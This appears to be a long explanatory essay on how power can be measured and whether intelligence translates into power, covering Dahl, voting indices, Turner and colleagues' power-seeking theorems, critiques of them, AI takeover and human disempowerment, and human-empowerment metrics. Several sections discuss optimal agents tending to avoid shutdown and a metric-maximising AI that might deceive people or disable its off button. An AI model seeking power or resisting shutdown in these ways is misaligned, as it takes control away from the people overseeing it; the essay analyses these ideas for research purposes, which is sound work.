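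A randomised trial avoids the problem. The researcher randomly chooses who receives a message, so those who receive it and those who don't would on average have behaved alike without it. The share of each group that then does x estimates one of Dahl's two probabilities. The difference between the shares, called the *persuasion effect*, estimates M for that message, response and population.

Suppose that 340 of 1,000 people who read an AI system's argument sign a petition, compared with 300 of 1,000 who did not read it. The estimate of M is 0.34 − 0.30 = 0.04. With groups of this size, chance alone makes the estimate quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.08. M is also an average, so if the argument wins over some readers and puts off an equal number, M is zero even though many people's behaviour changed.

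Dahl noted that M doesn't depend on what A intended. That is a drawback if power means bringing about *intended* effects, since a chatbot could shift opinions by accident. To address this, researchers can randomly assign the system a side to argue for and check whether people's opinions move toward that side.

### Agendas and desires

The best-known objection to Dahl's approach is that it misses power exercised without an observable decision. In the 1960s Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that people also exercise power by keeping issues off the agenda. Steven Lukes went further in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), arguing that the most effective power prevents conflict from arising by shaping what people want.

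One of Lukes's main examples, from a study by Matthew Crenson, compares two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago adopted air pollution controls in 1949, but Gary, which depended on a single company, U.S. Steel, waited until 1962. On Crenson's account, the company hardly had to act, because its reputation kept the subject from coming up. A researcher who looked only at council votes would have missed this influence.

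Dahl's formula can accommodate some of this. We can replace an action by U.S. Steel with the presence of a dominant company, then compare towns with and without one. Crenson did roughly that. The difficulty is mostly with the evidence, because towns differ in many other ways and researchers can't randomly assign steel companies to them.

Control over desires is harder to measure. If A has already taught B to want x, B will do x whether or not A gives the order. The probability that B does x is then close to 1 in both cases, so M, the difference between the two probabilities, is close to zero when A's control is most complete. To detect that control, a researcher would need a comparison group that had never been under A's influence. A two-week trial of a chatbot has no such group if all its participants have used similar chatbots for years. Lukes also needed to say what people would want if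 nobody had shaped their desires, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish that.

### Whether one side's gain is another's loss

Dahl's M measures "power over". Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, examines what happens when people confuse this with "power to". He assumes that AI systems will gain a great deal of power and asks whether people would lose theirs as a result. According to a simple argument, they would, because more power for one party always means less for another.

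Bales accepts this for what he calls *domination*, or illegitimate power over someone, since whoever dominates must have somebody to dominate. It doesn't hold for *power to*, the ability to do things. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and can do more than before, but so can the patients. People usually expect AI systems to seek power because things like money are useful for almost any goal, which is a reason to seek *power to*. The simple argument therefore uses "power" in two different senses.

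Power over others need not disempower them. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the players train and who plays where, but with their consent and for their benefit. He distinguishes domination from two other losses. People suffer *incapacitation* when they can no longer build a good life for themselves, for example because they can't get food or form friendships, and *disenfranchisement* when humans no longer have a say in the direction of civilisation. People can suffer one of these losses without the others. For example, an AI system that grew rich and hired people would be directing their work, but might leave them more able to run their daily lives than before.

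AI systems could still disempower people by gaining "power to", the ability to bring about outcomes. They might take land, energy or other scarce resources, or use what they had gained to control people. Bales thinks the case for control is strongest at intermediate levels of capability. A weak system couldn't control people, while a very strong one might have no use for human labour and nothing to fear from human resistance. Even an intermediate system might gain more from trade than from force, because people would fight back and could use other AI systems to do so. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require an extremely powerful AI. Measuring AI capabilities therefore can't replace measuring how much people are still able to do.

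### Forty-nine votes that count for one

People with very different resources can have equal power, even when the rules are completely explicit. Suppose that three shareholders, Ann, Bob and Carol, have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and that a motion needs 51 to pass. Bob and Carol have equal voting power, although Bob has 49 times as many votes, because each can pass a motion with Ann's support but not without it.

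In 1965, the lawyer John Banzhaf proposed measuring power by listing every winning coalition and counting how often each member is *critical*, meaning that the coalition would lose if that member left.

| Winning coalition | Votes | Critical members |
|---|---|---|
| Ann and Bob | 99 | Ann, Bob |
| Ann and Carol | 51 | Ann, Carol |
| Ann, Bob and Carol | 100 | Ann |

Ann is critical three times, and Bob and Carol once each, so Ann has 60% of the five critical positions and the others have 20% each. Bob's 49 votes give him no more power than Carol's single vote, because each of them can win only with Ann, and Ann needs just one of them. If Carol sold her share to Ann, Ann would have 51 votes and could pass everything alone, and Bob would have no power.

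In real institutions, a member can have many votes and still have no influence on the result. In 1964 the six members of the county board in Nassau County, New York, had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a motion needed 58 to pass. Any two of the three members with the most votes could pass it. If only one of those three supported a motion, it could get at most 56 votes, so the member with 21 votes could not affect any result.

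Riker describes an older index by Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik. To calculate it, we imagine members joining a coalition one at a time, in every possible order, and count how often each member supplies the deciding vote. Ann's share is two thirds, and Bob and Carol have one sixth each. The indices give Ann different shares, but they all give Bob and Carol equal shares.

Riker compared five formal definitions of power and found at least four different meanings. If three people have equal influence on a result and none on one another, the Shapley–Shubik index, which measures control over the outcome, gives each a third of the power. Dahl's measure, which is about control over other people, gives zero for every pair. Both voting indices ignore everything about the members except their votes. Carol gets 20% however well she negotiates, so the index measures almost only her position.

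### Averaging over goals

Most positions do not come with a voting rule. Alexander Turner, Logan Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proposed a more general measure of power to, which they wrote in capitals:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here s is the agent's current situation, or *state*. A reward function R represents a possible goal by giving every state a number. V* is the most reward an agent starting from s could collect in the long run, where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent has no control over it. The fraction in front turns the total into roughly an average per step. Finally, they average over goals drawn from a distribution D.

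Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence averages a given agent's performance over environments. POWER instead takes one environment and a position in it, and averages, over the goals an agent might have, how well it could do from there by acting optimally. Because POWER assumes perfect skill, it measures the agent's position rather than how skilled the agent is.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state gets that state's reward, which is 1/2 on average. If it can move to either of two states and stay there, it takes the better one and expects 2/3. With three options it expects 3/4, and with n options it expects n/(n+1).

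Real agents do not play perfectly, but it is easy to add skill to this example. Let q be the chance that an agent picks the best of its options, and let it pick at random otherwise. It then expects

$$\frac12 + q\left(\frac{n}{n+1} - \frac12\right)$$

| Options | Perfect chooser (q = 1) | Weak chooser (q = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Very many | close to 1.00 | close to 0.60 |

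The weak chooser with three options scores 0.55 and the perfect chooser with one scores 0.50, so position can outweigh skill. Skill can also outweigh position, since a perfect chooser with two options beats the weak chooser however many options the weak chooser has. Skill and position multiply in this formula, so an agent gains nothing from skill if it has only one option, and nothing from extra options if it always picks at random. The example favors the weak chooser because it assumes that picking at random from several options is no worse on average than having one. In real life, some of the extra options may be disasters.

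POWER depends heavily on the choice of D. If the only goal in D is to be in the dead end, the dead end has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues address this by comparing every way of swapping the rewards between states. Suppose that one state offers everything another does and more, once the states are relabelled. Then for each goal that favours the poorer state, a swap produces one that favours the richer state, so at least as many goals favour the richer state as the poorer one. They use similar reasoning to prove that, in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown, because designers often model shutdown as a single state with no way out. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions favour staying alive, although few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

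Even in their framework, the move that leads to more POWER is not always the best one. They give a small environment where one move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3. With the same evenly spread rewards, the first move has only a one-in-three chance of being optimal.

### What the theorems do not show

Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say their results do not prove that superintelligent AI systems would seek power. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that the results fall far short of such a proof. Thorstad gives himself as an example: he hopes to be paid every month, and more money would help with many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank. An argument for catastrophe has to show that a wide range of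 intelligent agents would pursue something so far that humanity permanently lost control, while the theorems show at most that agents tend to keep their options open.

Thorstad also objects to counting goals. An agent that meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. If you shuffle the moral values of these acts, most of the resulting rankings will put another act above helping. This is no evidence that a reasonably decent agent will harm her. Similarly, the number of possible reward functions that favour resisting shutdown is little evidence about which ones designers will produce. A defender of the theorems could reply that designers often fail to produce the goals they intend. Thorstad agrees that this might be argued, but it would take evidence about training, which the theorems don't contain.

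In one clever example, he replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it does harmless things like counting sheep. The same theorems then imply that most reward functions favour going to Dreamland. Either real agents would go there, which gives designers an easy way to make them harmless, or they would recognise it as another form of shutdown and avoid it, which means that counting states is a poor guide to their behaviour.

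Dreamland is also a problem for POWER as a measurement. With evenly spread rewards, an agent in a single shutdown state has a POWER of 0.50. If the modeller splits that state into 99, with free movement between them, the agent's POWER rises to 0.99, although it can do no more to the outside world than before. The result depends on how the modeller divides the world into states and on which differences between them could matter to a goal. The rules of a board game mostly settle these questions, but for a company or a country the modeller has to choose.

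### Other agents, and the power people have left

In POWER, other people's behaviour is part of the fixed rules that determine which state follows which, so nobody in the model learns, bargains or forms an alliance against the agent. *Defining dangerous AI* (2025) addresses this with the concept of *power-intelligence*, which assesses an agent's capacity to exert influence across a class of similar environments that contain other agents.

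The paper then looks at how the agents relate to one another, including whether they compete, depend on each other or complement each other's abilities. It classes an AI system as dangerous if it combines high power-intelligence with relations that might give it a reason to harm others. On this view, being AGI is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to be dangerous. This is better than using AGI as the warning sign, because two equally capable systems can have very different reasons to resist people or cooperate with them. As with Legg and Hutter's formula, though, the result has to depend on which environments one includes.

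Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham measure the power of the humans instead. They want an AI system to have the preservation of human power as its objective, which requires a number for it. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, introduced such a metric, and Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derived a revised version largely from a list of axioms. In the newer version, a person's power in state s is

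$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

where g runs over the goals that the person might have, and C is the probability that they would reach g if they tried, with a discount for delay. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. A person who can choose with certainty between two outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power, and one who can choose between eight has 3 bits. The exponent penalises unreliable options. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, each with two possible results, has four goals with a probability of 1/2 each. The sum is 4 × 1/4 = 1, which comes to 0 bits.

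Unlike POWER, this metric models how people really behave, including their mistakes, rather than assuming perfect play. For example, a person might pick the right item from a menu with fair but limited accuracy, which a standard model can represent by making the right item e² (about 7.4) times as likely to be chosen as any one wrong item. Leaving out the discount, a menu of six items gives this person about 1.1 bits. A hundred items give about −1.1 bits, because the person picks the right one only 7% of the time. Someone who never made a mistake would get 6.6 bits from the same hundred. An AI system that maximised the metric would therefore offer the error-prone person about six choices.

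Heitzig and Potham combine several people's power with a formula that gives the most weight to those who have the least. At the setting used in their earlier paper, if one person's power falls from 1 bit to 0, no increase in the power of another person who has 1 bit can make up for the loss. This is a strong moral commitment, and they acknowledge that some readers may find it extreme.

The metric partly addresses Lukes's concern because it covers all the goals people might have, not just the ones they have now, so an AI system can't raise the score by teaching people to want only what they already get. But Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their system might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them reach more goals. It would also usually disable a button that destroyed it, because people could do less without its help. The measure can therefore count people as gaining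 power even when they lose the ability to get rid of the system.

So far, the evidence that the method works comes from a very small test. In the 2025 paper, a simulated robot shared a grid of squares with one simulated human, who was stuck behind a locked door. The robot did not know where the human wanted to go, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

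### Which of these could be estimated for a real AI system

Dahl's M is the most practical measure because it requires only random assignment and an observable response, not a model of the whole world. It can also separate capability from position. A developer could take two models of different capability, give each either an e-mail account alone or an e-mail account and a small budget, and measure how many volunteers each gets to complete a tedious form. Comparing the two models with the same resources shows the effect of capability, while comparing one model with and without the budget shows the effect of position. If the more capable model gains more from the budget, capability and position reinforce each other, as in the example with three options.

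The limits on M are practical and ethical. Nobody would approve a randomized trial in which an AI system tries to take over government ministries around the world. Trials can measure many small influences, but adding them up to estimate a large one requires assumptions about whether they last and whether people start to resist.

Voting indices can be calculated exactly when an organisation's decision rules are written down. Suppose a company pays an invoice only if its AI agent and at least one of two managers approve it. The winning coalitions are the same as for Ann, Bob and Carol, so the agent has 60% of the formal power and each manager has 20%. The index doesn't measure the extra influence the agent gains if a manager approves whatever it has approved, which is the most likely source of extra influence. The company could test for this by having the agent approve some bad invoices at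 random and counting how many the managers let through.

Researchers can estimate the *empowerment* of an agent working in a computer environment, which is how much information its actions carry about what happens next. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) does this from text records of what agents did and saw, and proposes the result as a proxy for their capability. It is one of the few measures designed for systems like those now in use. But it counts useless effects too, so an agent that made random changes to a file system could score well. And if an agent always took the same action in the same situation, its next action would carry no information and score zero, however important that action was.

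Nobody can calculate POWER for a system at work in the economy, because nobody can list all the possible states or work out the best way to act. Researchers could get a rougher measure by giving an agent many different goals in the same test environment, with the same accounts and tools, and recording how many it achieves. This would measure the agent's skill and position together, and repeating the test with fewer tools would show how much of the result came from the tools. Measuring power-intelligence would require a similar test that includes other agents, preferably people, with their own reasons to help or obstruct. The results of that test would be useful only to the extent that its situations resemble the ones the system later meets.

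The human-power metric is the furthest from being usable on a real system because it needs a model of the world, a list of possible human goals and a model of how people behave. Heitzig and Potham leave methods for large environments to a later paper. They also haven't studied how people affect what others can achieve, so the metric mostly omits power over other people. A hospital or city office could still use a simpler version by periodically checking how many tasks on a fixed list its staff can do with the AI system switched off.

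## What does human experience show about intelligence and power?

Both sides in the debate about AI cite humans' long record of gaining power over one another and over other species. Sceptics point out that the cleverest people do not run the world. Those who expect AI to become very powerful point out that humans dominate other species, including gorillas, which are much stronger but live only in the forest that humans have left them. Both observations are accurate, but neither is direct evidence of what a mind far more capable than a human one could do.

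### Test scores, pay and status

Income is only a rough measure of power, since money is one part of a person's position, but researchers have far more data on income than on influence. *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2015) includes a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, which Strenze first published in 2007. He used only studies that tested people's intelligence before measuring their success, and he left out samples of a single company or profession because their members are too alike. Across 31 samples with 58,758 people, the correlation between test score and income was 0.20 after he corrected for measurement errors. It was 0.23 in the best studies, which tested people before age 19 and recorded their income after age 29.

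A correlation of 0.20 is easier to understand in *standard deviations*, the usual unit for how far people are spread around an average. IQ tests set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so someone with an IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above the average, ahead of about 98% of people. If the relationship is a straight line, that person's expected income, also in standard deviations above the average, is

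$$r \times z = 0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$$

where r is the correlation and z the test score. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variance in income that goes with test scores, which is 0.2² = 0.04, or 4%. The other 96% goes with everything else, including luck. If both quantities followed a bell curve, about a third of people with an IQ of 130 would earn less than the average person.

Strenze found the same correlation of 0.20 between people's income and their parents' income, which most people would agree is a factor that matters. Test scores also predict education and occupation much better than they predict income. The table gives his results and several from other meta-analyses that he collects.

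| Outcome | Correlation with test score | Share of variance | Expected result at two standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.56 | 31% | +1.1 |
| Occupational status | 0.43 | 18% | +0.9 |
| Becoming a group's leader | 0.25 | 6% | +0.5 |
| Income | 0.20 | 4% | +0.4 |
| Popularity in a group | 0.10 | 1% | +0.2 |
| Success in negotiation | 0.07 | 0.5% | +0.1 |

The correlations tend to be lower where the outcome depends more on other people's decisions. Doing well at school takes much the same abilities as an IQ test, while a negotiator needs the other side to agree. The pattern is only approximate, and the negotiation figure comes from only five studies with 862 people, but most of the outcomes closest to power over others are in the lower half of the table.

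These figures don't establish that intelligence causes success. Children of educated, wealthy parents may do better both on tests and at work. Strenze concludes from the research that this explains only part of the correlation, because test scores still predict success among people with similar parents. Another part may come from institutions that select people by test score, as many American colleges do, so that the score itself helps them succeed, whatever it measures. An AI system doesn't gain a place at such an institution by scoring well, so this part of the correlation would not carry over to it.

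### The richest men in Sweden

Sweden used to test nearly every young man for military service. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compares the test scores of 59,000 of these men with their later earnings. The men took the tests at 18 or 19, and the researchers followed their earnings from 35 to 45, according to CORDIS's *Do you make much more money than others because you're smarter?*. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year. Above that it stayed level, at one standard deviation above the population average, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men who earned just less than them.

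If the correlation were only 0.2, we would expect the top 1% of earners to average about half a standard deviation above the mean in ability. The Swedish rich score about twice that, so pay and ability are more closely related in this data than in Strenze's. One likely reason is that the Swedish data covers eleven years of earnings, which evens out good and bad years. The plateau means that ability doesn't help predict who earns the most among men who already have high incomes, but ability can still matter for reaching a high income.

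The plateau may also be specific to Sweden. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis with several hundred thousand Finnish conscripts and found no levelling off. Average test scores were around the 60th percentile for men at the 80th percentile of earnings, about the 68th for men at the 90th, and the 80th for men in the top 1%, so scores rise faster toward the top. Terviö has no firm explanation for the difference. The two countries may separate wages from investment income differently, or future top earners in Sweden may have put less effort into the test. His data also replace the highest wages with a single figure, so they can't be used to rank men within the top 1%. Each study covers only men in one Nordic country, and University of Amsterdam (2023) adds that non-cognitive abilities may matter for top wages.

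In both countries, though, the average man in the top 1% of earners is clever but not exceptional. About a fifth of Finnish conscripts scored above that group's average.

### Chief executives

Chief executives have authority over staff and control a budget, so holding the job is a closer measure of power than income is. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, used the Swedish conscription tests to study 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The army had recorded each man's cognitive ability and height. A psychologist had interviewed him and graded his "noncognitive ability", which includes persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility.

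The median chief executive of a large company (assets above about $1.3 billion) scored higher than 83% of the population on cognitive ability and 92% on noncognitive ability, and was taller than 74%. Weighting the three traits by how well they predicted who became a chief executive gave noncognitive ability 58%, cognitive ability 31% and height 12%. By these weights, a centimetre of height counted nearly as much as one IQ point.

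The median large-company chief executive scored higher than 95% of men on the combined measure, but more than 60,000 men scored higher still. Many of them had chosen medicine or engineering, but about a third were managers, over a hundred for every large-company chief executive in the study. Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits appear necessary but not sufficient for reaching the top. "Necessary" is a little strong, since 31% of the large-company chief executives had cognitive scores in the range covering the lower three quarters of the population.

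Very few such jobs exist. If every manager in Sweden became more capable, the number of large companies to run would hardly change in the short run. Greater ability can improve one person's chance of getting such a job, but mostly by reducing someone else's.

In family firms, an executive's position doesn't depend on winning that competition. Founders and heirs who ran family companies had cognitive scores about half a standard deviation below those of chief executives in other companies. They may have had connections or early experience that made up for the difference. But the heirs had gained their authority partly through their parents, as a monarch does.

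Pay at the top is also far out of proportion to the measured traits. In the study, heads of large companies earned about twelve times as much as men outside the elite occupations. They still earned 9.7 times as much after Adams and colleagues adjusted for the three traits, which removed only about a tenth of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Economists have argued that a slightly better decision is worth a great deal in a very large firm, so small differences in skill could justify large differences in pay, and the rest of the gap is not necessarily luck. The same skill has larger effects in a stronger position, as it did for the agent choosing among several options in Turner and colleagues' model.

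### People who win office

*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) found that Swedish politicians are, on average, more capable than the population they represent. Several economic theories predict the opposite, because capable people can earn more outside politics. The study linked the military test scores of men born between 1951 and 1980 to records of everyone who ran for local or national office. Average scores rose at each step, from unsuccessful candidates to elected councillors to mayors to members of parliament. Mayors were 0.68 standard deviations above the population in cognitive ability, and members of parliament 0.84. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average member of parliament scored higher than about 80% of men.

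Family background explains only a small part of politicians' higher scores. Elected politicians also scored higher than their siblings, and that gap was 70% as large as the gap between politicians and the population. *Personality Traits and Cognitive Ability in Political Selection* (Jokela, Meriläinen and colleagues) found a similar order in Finland, where candidates scored above the population and elected politicians scored higher still.

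But ranking people by test score does not give the same order as ranking them by power. In large and middle-sized Swedish municipalities, people commonly consider the mayor more influential than an ordinary member of parliament, yet mayors score lower. Medical doctors had the highest cognitive scores of the groups that Dal Bó and colleagues compared. Academic economists and political scientists came next, but their leadership scores were among the lowest. Linköping University (2023) reports that in the study of top earners, cognitive ability did not explain differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, professors, judges and members of parliament.

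### Leaders and the people who follow them

Researchers have also studied who comes to lead smaller groups and how well they lead. *Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) combined 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership, which rose to 0.27 after correcting for samples in which everyone was rather similar. The correlation was stronger when studies measured a leader's intelligence by other people's impressions than by written tests. Looking clever may help a person become a leader, or people may judge someone to be clever because that person leads.

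A leader can perhaps be too intelligent for the job. Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, collected ratings of 379 middle managers from 2,905 subordinates, colleagues and bosses. They had complete data, including test scores, for 171 of the managers. Ratings of good leadership rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120, then fell.

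Simonton had predicted such a peak in 1985. In his model, a group member follows a leader's reasoning only if the leader is at most one standard deviation more intelligent. Members who are more intelligent than the leader become critics. If z is the leader's distance above the group's average and Φ(z) is the share of the group below the leader, then the leader's support is the share who follow minus the share who criticise:

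$$S(z) = \big[\Phi(z) - \Phi(z-1)\big] - \big[1 - \Phi(z)\big]$$

This is greatest when z = ½ + ln 2, or about 1.2, where 31% of the group can follow the leader and 12% are more intelligent. At z = 2 there are almost no critics left, but only 14% can follow. For office workers with an average IQ of about 106, the best leader in the model has an IQ of 106 + 1.2 × 15 = 124, which is close to what the study found.

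The study had 171 managers, few of them at the top of the range, so the fall after the peak is less certain than the rise before it. The study also measured what people thought of their managers, which can differ from what the managers achieved. The model assumes that leaders don't simplify what they say. A very capable person or AI system that could explain the same plan differently to each listener would avoid the penalty. But the model does capture the fact that a leader gets nothing from a good plan if the followers reject it.

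### Groups that think together

Most large achievements are the work of groups, so the intelligence that matters may belong to the group. In a 2010 study in *Science*, Anita Woolley and colleagues tested 699 people in groups of two to five. The groups solved puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgments and negotiated over limited resources. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others, as individuals do on mental tests, and a single factor, which Woolley's team called collective intelligence, accounted for about 43% of the variance. It correlated only weakly with the average intelligence of the members (0.15) and with that of the most intelligent member (0.19). Groups did better if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and worse if a few people did most of the talking.

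Critics disputed both the general factor and its causes. In 2017, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed data from several such studies, argued that the support for the factor was weak, and showed that a small number of people who made little effort could produce much of the pattern. The same year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran three studies with 312 people and found that individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. They did not find the effects of turn-taking or the number of women in the group that Woolley's team had reported.

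A 2021 meta-analysis by Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and again found a common factor. How well the members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. The sample is much larger than that of Bates and Gupta, but Woolley and her co-author Thomas Malone had also worked on the original paper, and the measure of how well members worked together comes partly from watching the same groups perform. It seems safe to say that collaboration adds something to individual ability, but how much is still open.

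These experiments also leave out most of what makes groups powerful. Three strangers in a laboratory cannot hire anyone, and they have no rivals and no reputation to lose. An army or a company can keep people working together for decades, including people who dislike one another, and no laboratory experiment has measured how that depends on the members' intelligence.

### Whole nations

In *Hive Mind* (2015), the economist Garett Jones makes the bolder claim that a nation's IQ matters much more than one's own. Within a country, one more IQ point goes with about 1% more pay. Jones and Joel Schneider estimated that, between countries, one more point in the national average goes with about 6% more output per worker. Compounded over 15 points, these differences come to about 16% more pay and 140% more output per worker.

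Jones attributes the gap to spillovers. He argues that people with higher scores save more, cooperate more readily in repeated dealings and vote for better economic policies, and that their neighbours share the benefits. Part of his evidence comes from experiments at American universities in which students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player gains by cheating but both do better by cooperating. Students cooperated more often at universities with higher admission test scores. If he is right, intelligence yields power mainly when many people have it and live under the same institutions.

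However, the national figures are of poor quality. Many come from a collection by Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, who often relied on small or unrepresentative samples and filled gaps with the scores of neighbouring countries. Their figure for Equatorial Guinea came from children in a home for the developmentally disabled in Spain. In 2010, Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the studies from sub-Saharan Africa and found an average more than ten points above Lynn and Vanhanen's. They also doubted that the tests measured the same thing there as in Europe. International school tests use better samples, and their scores also correlate with economic growth, but they measure what schools have taught.

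A separate problem with the causal reading is that wealth raises test scores, through better nutrition, less childhood disease and more schooling. Average scores in many industrial countries rose by about three points a decade during the twentieth century, far too fast for genetic change. If each point caused 6% more output, those gains would have produced growth of about 19% a decade, nearly all of a typical rich country's growth. A causal effect that large is hard to believe unless most of the rise in scores was in something other than the ability Jones means.

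Countries also differ in their laws, capital and trade, which hardly vary between two people in the same town. Michael Clemens, Claudio Montenegro and Lant Pritchett compared the wages of similar workers inside and outside the United States. They estimated that a typical Bolivian worker with the same skills would earn about 2.7 times as much in the United States. Jones could attribute this to more productive neighbours, but the worker also gains better machines, courts and roads, and wage figures alone aren't enough to separate these effects.

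### The gorilla argument

Differences in intelligence are much larger between species. Nick Bostrom observed in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Gorillas are stronger than people, so strength cannot explain this. If intelligence does, a machine much more intelligent than humans could come to control the fate of humanity, a worry that the computer scientist Stuart Russell later called "the gorilla problem". This could happen even if harming people was not the machine's goal. People have harmed gorillas mostly through farming, logging and hunting, not through any plan against them.

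One way to test the explanation is to compare apes with children who have not yet had much education. Esther Herrmann and colleagues did this in 2007 with 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. All took the same set of tests, which lasted several hours. The physical tasks involved finding hidden rewards, comparing quantities and using a stick to reach something. The social tasks involved following a gaze or a pointing hand, and copying a solution that someone had demonstrated.

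| | Physical tasks | Social tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

The children were no better than chimpanzees at dealing with objects, but much better at learning from others. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, and that children use these to learn other skills.

The children and apes were not tested on equal terms. A human gave the demonstrations, so only the children were learning from their own species. Many of the apes were adults, while the children's brains still had years to grow, so we can infer little about adult humans from a tie at age two and a half. Critics such as David Leavens have also argued that apes raised in institutions are a poor match for children raised in families. The result is good evidence that the social advantage appears early,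 but weaker evidence that humans have no general advantage in reasoning.

### Accumulated culture

Joseph Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna attribute human dominance mainly to *cumulative culture*, the knowledge that people inherit, improve a little and pass on. They call a society a "collective brain". In one lifetime, no individual could invent a kayak, a bow and a safe way to prepare a poisonous plant. People copy these things from successful neighbours, often without knowing why they work.

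In the 1820s, an epidemic killed many of the older Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland, who knew how to make kayaks, bows and fish spears. The survivors were as intelligent as before and depended on these tools, but they could not reinvent them. They went without them for about forty years, until a group of Inuit from the area around Baffin Island arrived and taught them how to make the tools again.

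Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues reproduced a small version of this in a laboratory in 2014. Students tried to recreate a picture with unfamiliar image-editing software, then wrote advice for the next "generation" of students. Students were randomly assigned to learn from either one predecessor or five. After ten generations, those with five teachers were far better at the task. It is more doubtful that the number of people also explains the growth of technology in prehistory. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that the archaeological evidence does not support this explanation.

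Culture cannot be the whole explanation either, because humans needed brains that could absorb a culture before it could make them powerful. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took a young chimpanzee called Gua into their home and raised her for nine months alongside their baby son, Donald. Gua wore clothes, ate at the table and responded to dozens of spoken phrases, but she never learned to speak. She had the tools, teachers and household of a human child, but could use only part of them.

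Henrich and Muthukrishna accept this, and think the two evolved together, with richer culture favouring brains that were better at learning it. If they are right, individual ability and accumulated culture multiply each other's effects, so human dominance can't be neatly credited to one or the other.

### Katja Grace's objection

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argued in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that people are powerful because they belong to a society that has accumulated knowledge, tools and ways of trading, not because of their individual intelligence. A person alone in the wilderness, without tools or anyone else's knowledge, has very little power. A machine that outperformed any one person would therefore still have to compete with the whole society, including any other machines that society uses.

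She also doubted that intelligence gives an overwhelming advantage even to people who have their society's resources. By her rough estimate, Americans with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,000 a year more than those with an average IQ. Elected politicians score somewhat higher than the general population, but the two distributions overlap a great deal. Mensa, the high-IQ society, is not a major force in the world. Elephants are more intelligent than gnats but have not displaced them. Money, allies and a reputation for honesty also help people gain power, and a new AI system may have none of these.

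Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein published a reply within weeks. On the first point, they answered that AI systems can use human culture too, and can share knowledge and cooperate with one another. Richard Ngo had argued similarly in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020) that developers can copy an AI system many times and that the copies could learn from each other. A lone human in the wilderness is therefore the wrong comparison for an AI system. Unlike Gua, who could not read, a language model has been trained on a large part of what people have written.

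That reply works well for written knowledge, but less well for parts of a society that can't be downloaded, such as ownership of land or the trust that lets a bank lend to a stranger. Copies of a system could cooperate with each other and still need people to accept their contracts.

The usual answer to the second point is that Grace's examples cover too small a range. Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that the distance between an unintelligent person and Einstein is tiny on a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees. All humans have nearly the same brain design, so comparing two of them is weak evidence about a machine that differs from both. Mensa's members are perhaps two standard deviations above average, and they compete against millions of equally clever people who never joined. Grace's comparison of elephants and gnats is a better example because the difference in ability is huge,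 but the two animals want very different things, and an elephant has no way to affect gnats in general. Humans have insecticides and reasons to use them, and they have eliminated malaria mosquitoes from some regions but not worldwide.

### What can be inferred for larger differences

On a busy motorway, engine power is a poor predictor of which car will arrive first, because traffic and the speed limit hold all the cars back and every car has enough power to keep up. Engine power still matters, since any of the cars will beat a bicycle, but that doesn't mean a car with ten times the power would arrive in a tenth of the time. Data from the cars alone can't show whether engine power matters or how much time ten times as much would save.

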